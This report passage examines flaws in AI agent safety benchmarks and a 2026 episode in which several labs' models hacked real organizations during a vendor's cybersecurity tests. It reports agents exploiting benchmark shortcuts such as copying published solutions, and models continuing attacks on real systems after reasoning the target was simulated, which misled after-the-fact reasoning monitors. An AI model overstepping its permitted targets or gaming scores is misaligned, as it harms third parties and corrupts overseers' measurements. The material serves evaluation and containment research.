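However, *τ²-Bench* avoids one of tau-bench's faults. To score a run, tau-bench resets its database and carries out the correct solution there for comparison, but it never restores the agent's version. Its own score is unaffected because it has already recorded the agent's result. But if a separate program scores the run afterwards, it finds the correct solution in the database and passes the agent. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect on 4,320 runs scored in this way. Correcting the fault lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent came first. *τ²-Bench* instead uses a fresh copy of the environment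 for each comparison.

The successor probably kept one fault and not the other because only one was a coding mistake. That was the leftover solution, which new code removed. Credit for doing nothing comes from the assumption that the right final state proves success, and a team can keep that assumption even if it rewrites all the code.

Leftover solutions can also spread through stored results. Chen cites an audit of tau-bench runs archived by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It found that the scoring code had added the correct actions to the end of 65.3% of 2,334 airline records. Anyone who grades these records without removing the additions may credit agents with work they didn't do.

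It is unclear whether later benchmarks inherited other faults. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's AI grader accepts an empty reply when a task has no answer. They also found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. Several safety benchmarks for web and desktop agents probably derive from these two, but Zhu and colleagues did not check the later benchmarks. A safety benchmark with its own scoring code might have avoided the grader fault but still contain tasks that website changes have broken.

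*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found similar defects in AgentDojo's tools. The tool for inviting someone to Slack ignores the email address it receives, so a grader that inspects the simulated workspace could not tell whether the agent had invited the wrong address. The car rental tool confirms an end time but does not store it. None of AgentDojo's tasks uses this tool, so the defect affects no current score, but it could affect a new benchmark that reuses the travel suite. Nobody seems to have checked AgentDojo's extensions for either defect.

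Scoring code that teams write separately also tends to go wrong in similar ways. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks, and all the flaws fit into eight recurring classes. But audits can stop faults from spreading. Maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 used AI agents to look for defective tasks, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the accepted repairs went into version 2.1.

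### Points earned through shortcuts

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,385 finished runs from 15 benchmarks for faults. Its method, HackDetect, uses a language model to check whether a benchmark left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the agent received credit as a result. HackDetect also counts runs in which the scoring code awards undeserved points by itself, but not runs in which the agent reads a hidden answer without using it.

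HackDetect flagged 67.0% of 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, mostly because the agents had found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. It also flagged 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab. On the other benchmarks it flagged at most 21.7% of runs, and on five of them it flagged none. The team had selected some of the runs because they looked suspicious, so these rates are not all comparable. In a sample of 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labeled, HackDetect missed nine of 38 copied solutions and raised two false alarms.

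Shao and colleagues could compare scores with and without the shortcut in five cases. The shortcut added between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest increase was on WildClawBench, where an empty submission received full marks.

The audit covered tests of ability, not safety, and did not check whether later benchmarks inherited the faults. Shao and colleagues warn that writing new tasks may not remove a shortcut, because the agent may still have access to the same information.

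### When a model plays the customer

A simulated user receives private instructions about its identity and goal. It can contradict itself, pursue a different goal, or invent the details an agent needs to verify its identity. Researchers call such an error critical if it can make even a perfect agent fail.

Measured error rates vary widely. *τ²-Bench* used human reviewers to check conversations in three kinds of customer service. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) did the same for a later benchmark in the family, while *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, used GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer. The *J-tau* figure comes from one agent paired with the simulated user that the benchmark's developers chose.

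| Benchmark | Conversations with any user error | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| *τ²-Bench*, retail | 40% | 12% |
| *τ²-Bench*, airline | 47% | 13% |
| *τ²-Bench*, telecom | 16% | 6% |
| *τ-Knowledge* | not reported | 2% |
| *J-tau* | 62.8% | 23.9% |

*AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that 4 of 312 simulated user replies (1.3%) were wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 12% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one wrong reply. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the simulated user raised the same agent's score from 39.2 to 44.5.

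The best test of a simulated user is to replace it with a person and change nothing else. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) runs this test on 165 tau-bench tasks, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), agents succeeded in 61% of *τ²-Bench* conversations with people, but only 7% to 40% with simulated users built on a small Llama model. Simulated users caused some of these failures. After the team removed failures caused by users or the environment, the rates were 75% with people and 30% to 70% with simulated users. Simulated users built on a larger model might do better.

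Leaderboards also share simulated users. According to *J-tau*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis uses a Qwen model as the simulated user. Sharing is riskier when the same model also grades the agent, as in the joint test by Singapore and Korea. If the model misclassifies confidential information as shareable, it may request that information as the user and then approve its disclosure as the grader.

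These studies measured errors and task success, but not how often a simulated user hides an agent's unsafe behavior. A simulated user could hide it by giving up before the agent reaches the dangerous step, or by granting a permission that a real customer would have refused.

### What a rule leaves out

Rule-based graders avoid the mistakes of language models but make different ones. Wang, Gu and colleagues compared the built-in rules of AndroidWorld, a benchmark for phone agents, with GPT-5-mini.

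| Grader | Accepted runs that were real successes | Real successes that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's rules | 98.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.9% | 93.6% |

The rules rarely accepted a failure but rejected about one success in eight, probably because they did not cover every way to complete a task. In a test of ability, this error is cautious because it lowers agents' scores. In a prompt injection test, the rule usually checks whether the attack succeeded, so the same strictness would make agents look safer than they are. A rule that missed one successful attack in eight would report an attack success rate of 35% when the true rate was 40%.

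Rules also miss whatever their designers chose not to check. In tau-bench, a run passes if the final database is correct and the agent's replies contain the required information. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used an AI grader to find runs that passed but broke procedure, for instance by departing from company policy or misreporting data. People checked all 131 runs it flagged in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94%. Every benchmark that checks only the final state has this blind spot, whether or not it shares code with tau-bench.

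An AI grader can sometimes reveal what a scoring rule omits. Li had four models grade two agents on tau-bench, where the benchmark's rule put the agents nine points apart. One grader reversed their order because it penalized one agent for a working habit that the rule ignores. Li treats the rule as the reference, but a company that cared about procedure might prefer the grader's ranking. A second rule that checked only the final state would have given the same result as the first, leaving no reason to look at how the agents worked.

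## A cybersecurity test environment used by several AI companies

A fault in a shared test environment can cause harm outside the test as well as distort results. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests supplied by the same Israeli startup, Irregular. Irregular says that a single issue caused all four companies' cases.

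Before releasing a model, AI companies run cybersecurity tests to find out how much it could help an attacker. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, the model must find a piece of secret information hidden on another machine in a simulated network. To measure what the model can do without the safeguards that normally block hacking, the companies turn them off. This is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

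### Seven runs

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

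All six runs involved Irregular's environment. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until the July review.

The six runs make up three incidents, each with a different fictional scenario. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, attacked a real company with the same name, and got into that company's database of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, and then entered a security company's systems. In the last, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by the time it published, and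 neither had noticed the intrusion.

In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The earliest of the other three was in April. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic reported these results in a September follow-up and confirmed that the same partner had built the tests in all four incidents, which now comprised seven runs.

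### The other companies

| Company | Public disclosure | What its models reached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 and September 9 | Three organizations in the first three incidents, and other third parties in the fourth |
| OpenAI | August 4 | One website |
| Meta | Early August | One outside service |
| Google | September 18 | Three companies |

OpenAI (2026) gives nearly the same account as Anthropic. OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but the environment was online by mistake, and the fictional target had the name of a real website. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents at other companies "from the same testing environment".

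Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. Meta said in a CNN report carried by KEYT that Irregular had notified it of the breach. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, quotes Irregular as calling the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

Google's case dates from May but became public only in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the case involved the same security issues as the others. Irregular had notified the companies in late July, and they announced their cases separately over the next seven weeks.

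All the cases involved an open internet connection, but it is less clear how much else they had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario in which the fictional company's name matched a real domain that Irregular's staff had overlooked. But Anthropic's first three incidents involved three scenarios, and only one of them had that problem, so the name cannot explain all the incidents.

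The name explains why models from different companies attacked the same website. Adding up the organizations in the table would therefore probably count at least one victim twice. Irregular has not published a total, and in August it declined to tell Martin whether the problem had affected any other clients.

### Incidents with other causes

Several other incidents that summer looked similar but had different causes. OpenAI's models, for example, reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability to escape a sealed environment, whereas in Irregular's tests the connection was already open.

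UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in a test that began on July 25, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the simulated networks they could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped the test's limits 19 times, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI told The Record that its investigation had found no harm (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*).

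CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, also lists a case in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 used a misconfigured test environment to reach outside resources. This case resembles the Irregular cases, but CERT-EU does not connect them.

### Why thousands of runs did not reveal the open connection

The companies all assumed that Irregular's test machines were cut off from the internet, and several of Anthropic's other precautions depended on this. Anthropic turned off its usual safeguards and set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret information, and a fictional company in the test had a real company's name. None of these could have hurt an outsider on a sealed network, but the open connection made all three dangerous at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer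 of defense, the configuration of the environment.

The nature of the misunderstanding is still unclear. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, and that these tests typically use the internet. Irregular says this connection was unintentional, but that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. Staff used to such tests might well have seen a working connection without suspecting a fault.

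Running the tests thousands of times did not reveal the open connection because it does not cause an error. Most runs stayed inside the simulation and looked normal. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and they usually occurred after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks by design, so an attack on a real company does not stand out.

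Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. A random sample of 1,000 of its 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six runs found in July. Reviewers would have needed to sample about 15,400 runs for a 50% chance of including at least one, and they would still have had to notice that the target was real.

Having more customers also added little evidence that the environment was safe. Each company's uneventful runs could seem to confirm its safety, but they all depended on the same assumption. Similarly, when benchmarks share a blind spot, passing more of them hardly lowers the probability of a flaw.

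The models had direct evidence of the fault, but their prompts gave them a reason to discount it. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, found that it could not, and then broke into outside systems. If its attempt to abort had ended the run and alerted someone, the fault might have been discovered in January.

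A much simpler check, trying to open a public website from the test machine, would probably have found the fault before the first run. Unlike a review of transcripts, this check works even if no model has misbehaved yet. Testers would need to repeat it for every scenario and after every change to the settings, and both companies would have to agree in advance on whether the machine should have internet access.

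Monitoring network traffic would have provided a second check. UK AISI discovered the problem in its own test after three days, when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour. Monitoring should be easier on a network that is supposed to be sealed, because any outside traffic is a warning sign.

### Effects on test results

This was a failure of isolation, and no published evidence shows that it distorted a safety score. The tests also measured how well models can hack, not whether an agent behaves safely. Seven runs are too few to change an average over many thousands, though they could matter for a scenario with only a few runs.

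But the connection could have affected scores even in runs that harmed nobody. A model might have found useful information online and scored higher than it would have on a sealed network, or wasted time on outside systems and scored lower. To measure the effect, the companies would have to compare runs that used the connection with runs of the same scenarios on a sealed network.

Any such distortion would matter because AI companies cite Irregular's results when they release models. For example, Irregular helped assess the hacking abilities of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI referred to that work in the models' system card, a published report on their capabilities and risks.

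### One incident or several

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), published in *The Next Web*, treats the cases as largely one problem. Constantin writes that if four companies had separately lost control of their models, the concern would be what the models can do, whereas a single misconfigured environment is a matter of managing a supplier. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to a similar argument from Irregular, telling The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident."

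Both views have merit because they concern different questions. The four companies' cases count as little more than one observation for estimating how often test environments fail to contain models. They are more informative about how models behave when containment fails, because different models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and carried on, while Gemini, according to Sabin, stopped as soon as it realized its target was real.

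Anthropic's research model also stopped, but it usually continued the attack when the company reran it from earlier points in the transcript, so stopping may have been luck.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

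Irregular's mistake exposed a blind spot in Anthropic's pre-release tests, which had given no sign of misconduct this severe. None of those tests had combined a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution with conflicting signs about whether the environment was real. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic has since built, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

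### Whether outside partners make testing more diverse

Anthropic argues that outside partners offer "environments and scenarios more diverse than we could build alone", along with independent assessments of its models. This is a good argument for a single company, because a partner's staff will think of dangers that the company's own staff have missed, and they have less reason to judge its models leniently.

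The argument is weaker for the industry as a whole. If four companies hire the same partner, each has more varied tests than before, but their outside tests also have more in common. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) cites a CNBC report that only a small number of organizations can run advanced cybersecurity tests of AI models, and names Irregular, METR and Apollo Research.

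Using several partners would limit how many tests a single fault could affect. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is consistent with the fault being confined to Irregular's environment, but it is weak evidence because METR runs different tests. Adding a second partner would not remove the need to check the first, since even a perfect record at METR could not have revealed an open connection at Irregular.

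Companies would not avoid such faults by doing all the testing themselves. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

### Changes since July

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules. Test machines should have no internet access by default, and partners should verify this before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. They should confirm that each task has a solution, because agents are more likely to look elsewhere when their target is offline.

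The rules also require prompts to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that might be false. During the run, a monitor given these limits should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model exceeds them.

If partners follow these rules, one wrong setting should no longer defeat every precaution, but the new defenses can still fail together. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's reasoning for dangerous behavior after a run. These monitors would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because its written reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The new monitors that block actions during a run caught such behavior reliably.

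Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers. It will also recheck fictional names before each run and has promised a public paper on best practices. Woodward pointed out that rechecking names helps only if the real domain appeared after Irregular designed the test, and Irregular has not established that it did. He also criticized Irregular for giving no dates, naming no one responsible, and providing no criteria outsiders could use to verify the improvements.

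OpenAI announced that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on internet access, monitoring and other conditions. Google's security staff worked with Irregular on changes to its procedures. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

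## How to combine results from related benchmarks

A developer who has run several safety tests on an agent has to combine the results into a judgment. If some of the tests share parts, a summary of the results can be misleading even when every score is correct.

Li and colleagues list each model's scores on four benchmarks side by side without combining them. Within AgentDojo, they take a simple average of the suites. *ShellBench* instead counts the attempts that met every correctness and safety criterion. Li and colleagues give margins of error for their scores, but *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces software for analyzing evaluations, describes reporting no uncertainty estimate as the status quo in the field.

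### Six results, three summaries

Suppose a developer runs an agent on six prompt injection benchmarks. Four belong to one family, and each finds unsafe behavior in 2% of cases. The other two, which are unrelated to the family and to each other, find 20% and 30%.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (4 × 2 + 20 + 30) / 6 | 9.7% |
| Average by family | (2 + 20 + 30) / 3 | 17.3% |
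| Worst result | Highest of the six | 30% |

The plain average is the expected rate for a case picked at random from one of the six benchmarks, itself picked at random. Few people need that figure, and it depends on how many versions of a benchmark happen to exist. Adding four more versions from the same family, each with a rate of 2%, would lower the plain average to 6.6% even though the agent had not changed. The average by family would stay at 17.3%, which is the rate to expect if the three kinds of test matter equally.

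The different kinds of attack may not matter equally. If 90% of the attacks the agent faces in use resemble those in the family, and 5% resemble those in each of the other benchmarks, the expected rate is 4.3%, which is lower than either average. To estimate harm in everyday use, a developer needs to know how often each kind of attack occurs, which benchmarks don't measure. The mix can also change, because attackers will favor whatever works.

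The worst result better indicates what such an attacker could achieve. It is also the figure to compare with a limit that the agent must meet in every setting. However, the highest of several scores tends to be too high, because it is often the one that chance raised the most. If six benchmarks have 50 independent cases each and the true rate on all of them is 10%, the highest score will average about 16%. Rerunning the worst benchmark with fresh cases gives an estimate without this bias.

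Counting passes has the same weakness as the plain average. With a limit of 5%, this agent passes four of six benchmarks but only one of three families.

### Rates that do not belong in one average

Averaging scores is useful only if they measure comparable things, and scores from AgentHarm and InjecAgent do not. An agent that scores 0% on one and 40% on the other has a different problem from an agent that scores 20% on both, and probably needs a different remedy. It makes more sense to combine results for the same danger and report different dangers separately.

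Even two attack success rates may not be comparable if the benchmarks treat invalid answers differently. In the InjecAgent results from Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B resisted between 12% and 74% of attacks, depending on whether its many invalid answers count as successful attacks or as safe. Averaging its score with one from a benchmark that counts every run would hide this uncertainty.

Outcomes can also differ in severity, but Li and colleagues found that only 2 of their 40 benchmarks, ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench, give more weight to worse ones. On the others, an agent's average score could improve even if an update made it send fewer unnecessary notifications but transfer more money to the wrong accounts.

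### Margins of error for cases that share a source

The standard error of a score measures how much the score would typically vary across new sets of cases of the same kind. For a yes-or-no test with score p and n cases, the usual formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), which assumes that the cases are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, when cases are not independent. A cluster is a group of cases with a common source, such as several questions about one text.

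To apply the method, a tester first subtracts the average score from each case's score. The tester then multiplies these differences for every pair of cases in the same cluster and adds up the products:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)).

Here SE is the usual standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If the cases in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the cases are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

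For example, suppose a team makes 100 attacked cases from 25 templates, four from each. The attack succeeds in every case from five of the templates and in no others, so the attack success rate is 20%. The usual standard error is 4 percentage points, but the standard error clustered by template is 8 points, the same as for 25 independent cases.

Miller calculated both kinds for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each text, and MGSM contains the same math problems in ten languages.

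| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,040 independent ones, because precision grows only with the square root of the number of cases. The correction for RACE-H is small, so a shared source does not always reduce precision much.

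The margin of ±3.9 points for GPT-4o on AgentDojo comes from the usual formula, which treats all 629 cases as independent. But the cases come from only 97 user tasks. If all the cases from each task had the same outcome, the margin would be about ±10 points. The correct margin is probably between the two, but AgentDojo's published averages are not enough to calculate it. The cases also share attacker goals, so a full analysis would have to group them by both task and goal.

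Running the same cases again reduces the variance of the average score only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two runs per question then reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. More runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. To compare two models, Miller recommends subtracting their scores case by case before calculating the standard error, so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

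*evalci* (2026) provides free software for these calculations, using routines that are all decades old. These routines work best with many clusters. A benchmark made from dozens of templates may have enough, but a set of six benchmarks from three families has too few.

### Studies from the same laboratory

Researchers in medicine and education have a similar problem when they combine published studies in a meta-analysis, since one laboratory may have contributed several of them. Hedges (2010), in *Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates*, writes each study's result as

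Tᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ,

where θᵢ is the true value in that study's setting and εᵢ is the error in estimating it. Results can be related through either term.

If two benchmarks reuse the same cases, their errors are related because an unlucky selection of cases affects both. Adding more cases would reduce these errors. If two benchmarks instead use the same attack wording in different cases, their true rates are related because both depend on how the agent responds to that wording. Adding more cases with the same wording would not change this relationship.

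Analysts seldom know how strongly results are correlated. In *Robust variance estimation in meta-regression with dependent effect size estimates* (2010), Hedges, Tipton and Johnson proposed a method that doesn't require this knowledge. As Pustejovsky and Tipton (2021) explain, analysts start with a working model, a rough guess about the correlations, and use it to weight each result. They measure how far each result falls from the weighted average, add up these deviations within each group of related results, and square the totals to calculate the standard error. If the results in a group are all too low, they therefore count as one large deviation instead of several small ones. With enough groups, the standard error is valid even if the guess was wrong, though a poor guess makes the estimate less precise.

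In the six-benchmark example, the four related results each fall 7.7 points below the plain average. If every benchmark has equal weight, the standard error is 4.6 points when all six count as separate and 6.4 points when the four count as a group.

Getting enough groups is difficult. Simulations by Hedges, Tipton and Johnson suggest that their method can be accurate with as few as 20 to 40 studies. *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (2015) offers corrections for smaller numbers of studies, which otherwise tend to produce too many false positives. But three families are very few for any method. If an analyst treats each family's average as one observation, the rough 95% range for the average across all such families is 17.3% plus or minus 35 points, with an upper limit of 53%. Treating the six benchmarks as independent lowers that limit to 23%.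 The wider range has little practical use, but it better reflects how little an analyst can infer about a fourth family from three.

Ignoring dependence can also shift the estimate. In the simulations in *Assessing meta-regression methods for examining moderator relationships*, ignoring it left the estimates nearly unbiased but made false positives more common. For the six benchmarks, the estimate does shift, because the family with the most members also has the lowest rate and pulls the plain average down.

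### A model with several layers

Another approach is to model the groups explicitly. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) does this for AI evaluations with hierarchical Bayesian models, in which cases belong to benchmarks and benchmarks belong to domains such as coding. Analysts assume that the domains' true scores come from a common distribution, and they estimate its center and spread along with the scores. They start with a prior for each unknown quantity and update it with the data to get a range of plausible values for every layer.

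Luettgau and colleagues object that Miller's approach relies on large samples. They suggest at least 20 to 30 results per group for such methods. Collecting that many can be expensive because a single task in some benchmarks costs hundreds of dollars to run. Hierarchical models can work with fewer results because they estimate each group partly from the other groups' results, which is called partial pooling.

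Suppose the benchmarks in a family have an average attack success rate of 10%, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points around it. A new benchmark in the family has a measured rate of 30%, with a standard error of s points. In a simplified version of the model, the new result gets a weight of 4²/(4² + s²) and the family's average gets the rest. If s is 2 points, the weight is 0.8 and the combined estimate is 26%. If s is 8 points, the weight is 0.2 and the estimate is 14%.

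This usually improves accuracy, because extreme results from small samples are often partly due to luck. In safety testing, however, an extreme result may be the first sign of a danger that the other benchmarks in the family miss. If the new benchmark's 30% result came from a new kind of attack, lowering the estimate to 14% would be a mistake. An analyst who knew about the attack could put the benchmark in its own group, but the scores alone would not justify doing so.

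Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate their method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. Their hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, at roughly two thirds, with a much wider uncertainty range. Averaging the two domain scores would give nearly the same figure, but the team argues that the standard error of that average would be unreliable. With only two domains, the hierarchical model's uncertainty range also depends heavily on the prior.

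Under one of their rules, two models are equivalent if the range for one lies entirely within the range for the other. This could be risky for safety claims, because a model tested on only five cases has a very wide range, which could easily contain the range for a well-tested model. A developer who wanted to show that a new agent was as safe as the old one would then have a reason to test the new one less.

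According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* documentation, the accompanying software works specifically with logs from Inspect. Analysts can add a layer for the runtime, but they can estimate its effect only if some results come from a different runtime.

### Climate models that share code

Climate scientists have studied shared code for longer. Research institutions around the world submit results from their climate models to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Researchers have often averaged these results with equal weights, even though the institutions borrow code from one another.

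*Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperatures and rainfall were. Models produced similar results if they came from the same institution, were successive versions of the same model, or had the same atmospheric component. A follow-up, also called *Climate model genealogy*, found that the next generation agreed better with observations but that most of its models were still closely tied to their predecessors, so models can improve without becoming more independent.

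*Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) traces the code history of 167 climate models and identifies 12 main families. On average, the two latest generations of models predict different amounts of warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide. Weighting the models by family or code removed part of this difference, so some of it came from which families had contributed more models.

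The simplest correction for related climate models is to use one model per institution. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) recommends this for general purposes, provided that researchers also remove near-copies from other institutions and keep clearly different models from the same institution. This approach has given results reasonably close to those of more elaborate methods. The equivalent for benchmarks is to average by family.

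More elaborate weights can depend on almost any choice an analyst makes, including the region, the period and the set of observations. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore discourage weighting models without testing the weights on data not used to set them. In one test, researchers remove a climate model from the set and treat its output as the real climate. They use its simulated past to weight the other models, then check whether the weighted average predicts its future better than an unweighted average does.

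Benchmark users could likewise hold out one family at a time and predict its rate from the others. In the six-benchmark example, the plain average predicts 5.6% for the benchmark with a rate of 30%, while averaging by family predicts 11%. For the benchmark with a rate of 20%, the predictions are 7.6% and 16%. Both methods predict 25% for the family with a rate of 2%. Averaging by family is more accurate in two cases and equally inaccurate in the third, but a real comparison would need many more families. A good result would not rule out a bias that all the families share, as Abramowitz and colleagues warn about climate models.

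### Objections to weighting by independence

Annan and Hargreaves (2017) point out in *On the meaning of independence in climate science* that climate models may be similar because they are all accurate, in which case giving less weight to similar models would penalize the best ones. Two careful benchmarks for the same danger should also produce similar scores, so similar scores are a poor reason to reduce their weight. Lineage is a better reason because it shows whether the benchmarks share parts, regardless of their scores.

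But Kuma and colleagues note that reducing the weight of related models can discard useful evidence, since a team may base its model on an existing one because that one is good. Weighting for diversity can also give outliers too much influence. The average by family gives the benchmark with the 30% rate as much weight as four others combined. If a faulty grader caused that rate, this average would exaggerate the danger more than the plain average does. Such faults can be large, as in Agent Security Bench, so benchmark users should look for them before choosing weights.

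Annan and Hargreaves also criticize attempts to count effectively independent models. One study had reduced a set of 24 climate models to about 8. If eight estimates are truly independent and each is equally likely to be too high or too low, all eight fall on the same side of the truth with probability

2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128.

The models' full range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, would therefore contain the true value with about 99% confidence. Annan and Hargreaves find this implausible because all climate models share some limitations. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) calls such limitations inevitable, since every model relies on the same incomplete knowledge and similar technology.

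The effective number of tests can be misleading in the same way. An estimate based on how much benchmark scores differ does not account for an error that affects every score equally.

### What no weighting can reveal

These methods correct overconfidence in existing results, but they can't reveal a danger that no test looks for. For example, if an agent resists every attack, every case's score equals the average, so the clustered standard error is zero however the tester groups the cases.

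Other formulas avoid this problem. For models that resisted all 50 InjecAgent attacks, Li and colleagues give a 95% range of 0% to 7% for the failure rate. If the 50 cases had come from ten templates, and all cases from the same template had the same outcome, there would be only ten independent cases and the same formula would give 0% to 28%. A hierarchical model would also allow for a failure rate above zero. But all these ranges apply only to more cases of the same kind.

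Changing the weights cannot solve the problem, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest results in it. No average of tool-output scores could have revealed Gemini-3-Flash's weakness to hostile text in tool descriptions, which took a different test to find.

### One common suite or deliberate variety

Li and colleagues recommend a common set of 8 to 10 benchmarks, which they call an "anchor suite", because they say fragmentation makes it nearly impossible to compare models across risks. A fixed suite would also let researchers track whether agents are becoming safer. Basic facts about benchmarks are often missing too. Of the 45 benchmarks and related resources in the survey, 26 lack a task count or a tool count in the comparison table.

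Shared code can spread a repair to everyone who uses it, as happened with CAISI's fixes to AgentDojo, but it can spread a mistake the same way. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train their models to do well on a few well-known benchmarks, and the choice of benchmarks could entrench today's ideas about which dangers matter.

Alternatively, some teams could deliberately build tests with different environments, attack formats and graders. Others could replicate existing tests by writing their own software from a description, as Singapore and Korea did for their joint test.

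The similar designs in the survey suggest that letting teams work separately is not enough to produce this variety. Climate scientists call CMIP an "ensemble of opportunity" because it contains whatever institutions chose to submit, with no plan for covering the range of possibilities. Today's agent benchmarks have also accumulated without such a plan.

An anchor suite works well for comparing models. Replications are more useful for checking whether a rate is correct, and new designs are more useful for finding dangers that the suite leaves out. Organizers could keep most of the suite fixed for comparison and reserve one or two places for new kinds of test.

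Researchers could replicate a few benchmarks at a time. For example, if all ten benchmarks in a suite run on the same software, a second team could rebuild three of them, chosen at random, on different software.

| Benchmarks affected by a fault in the original software | Chance that the second team rebuilds at least one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 92% |

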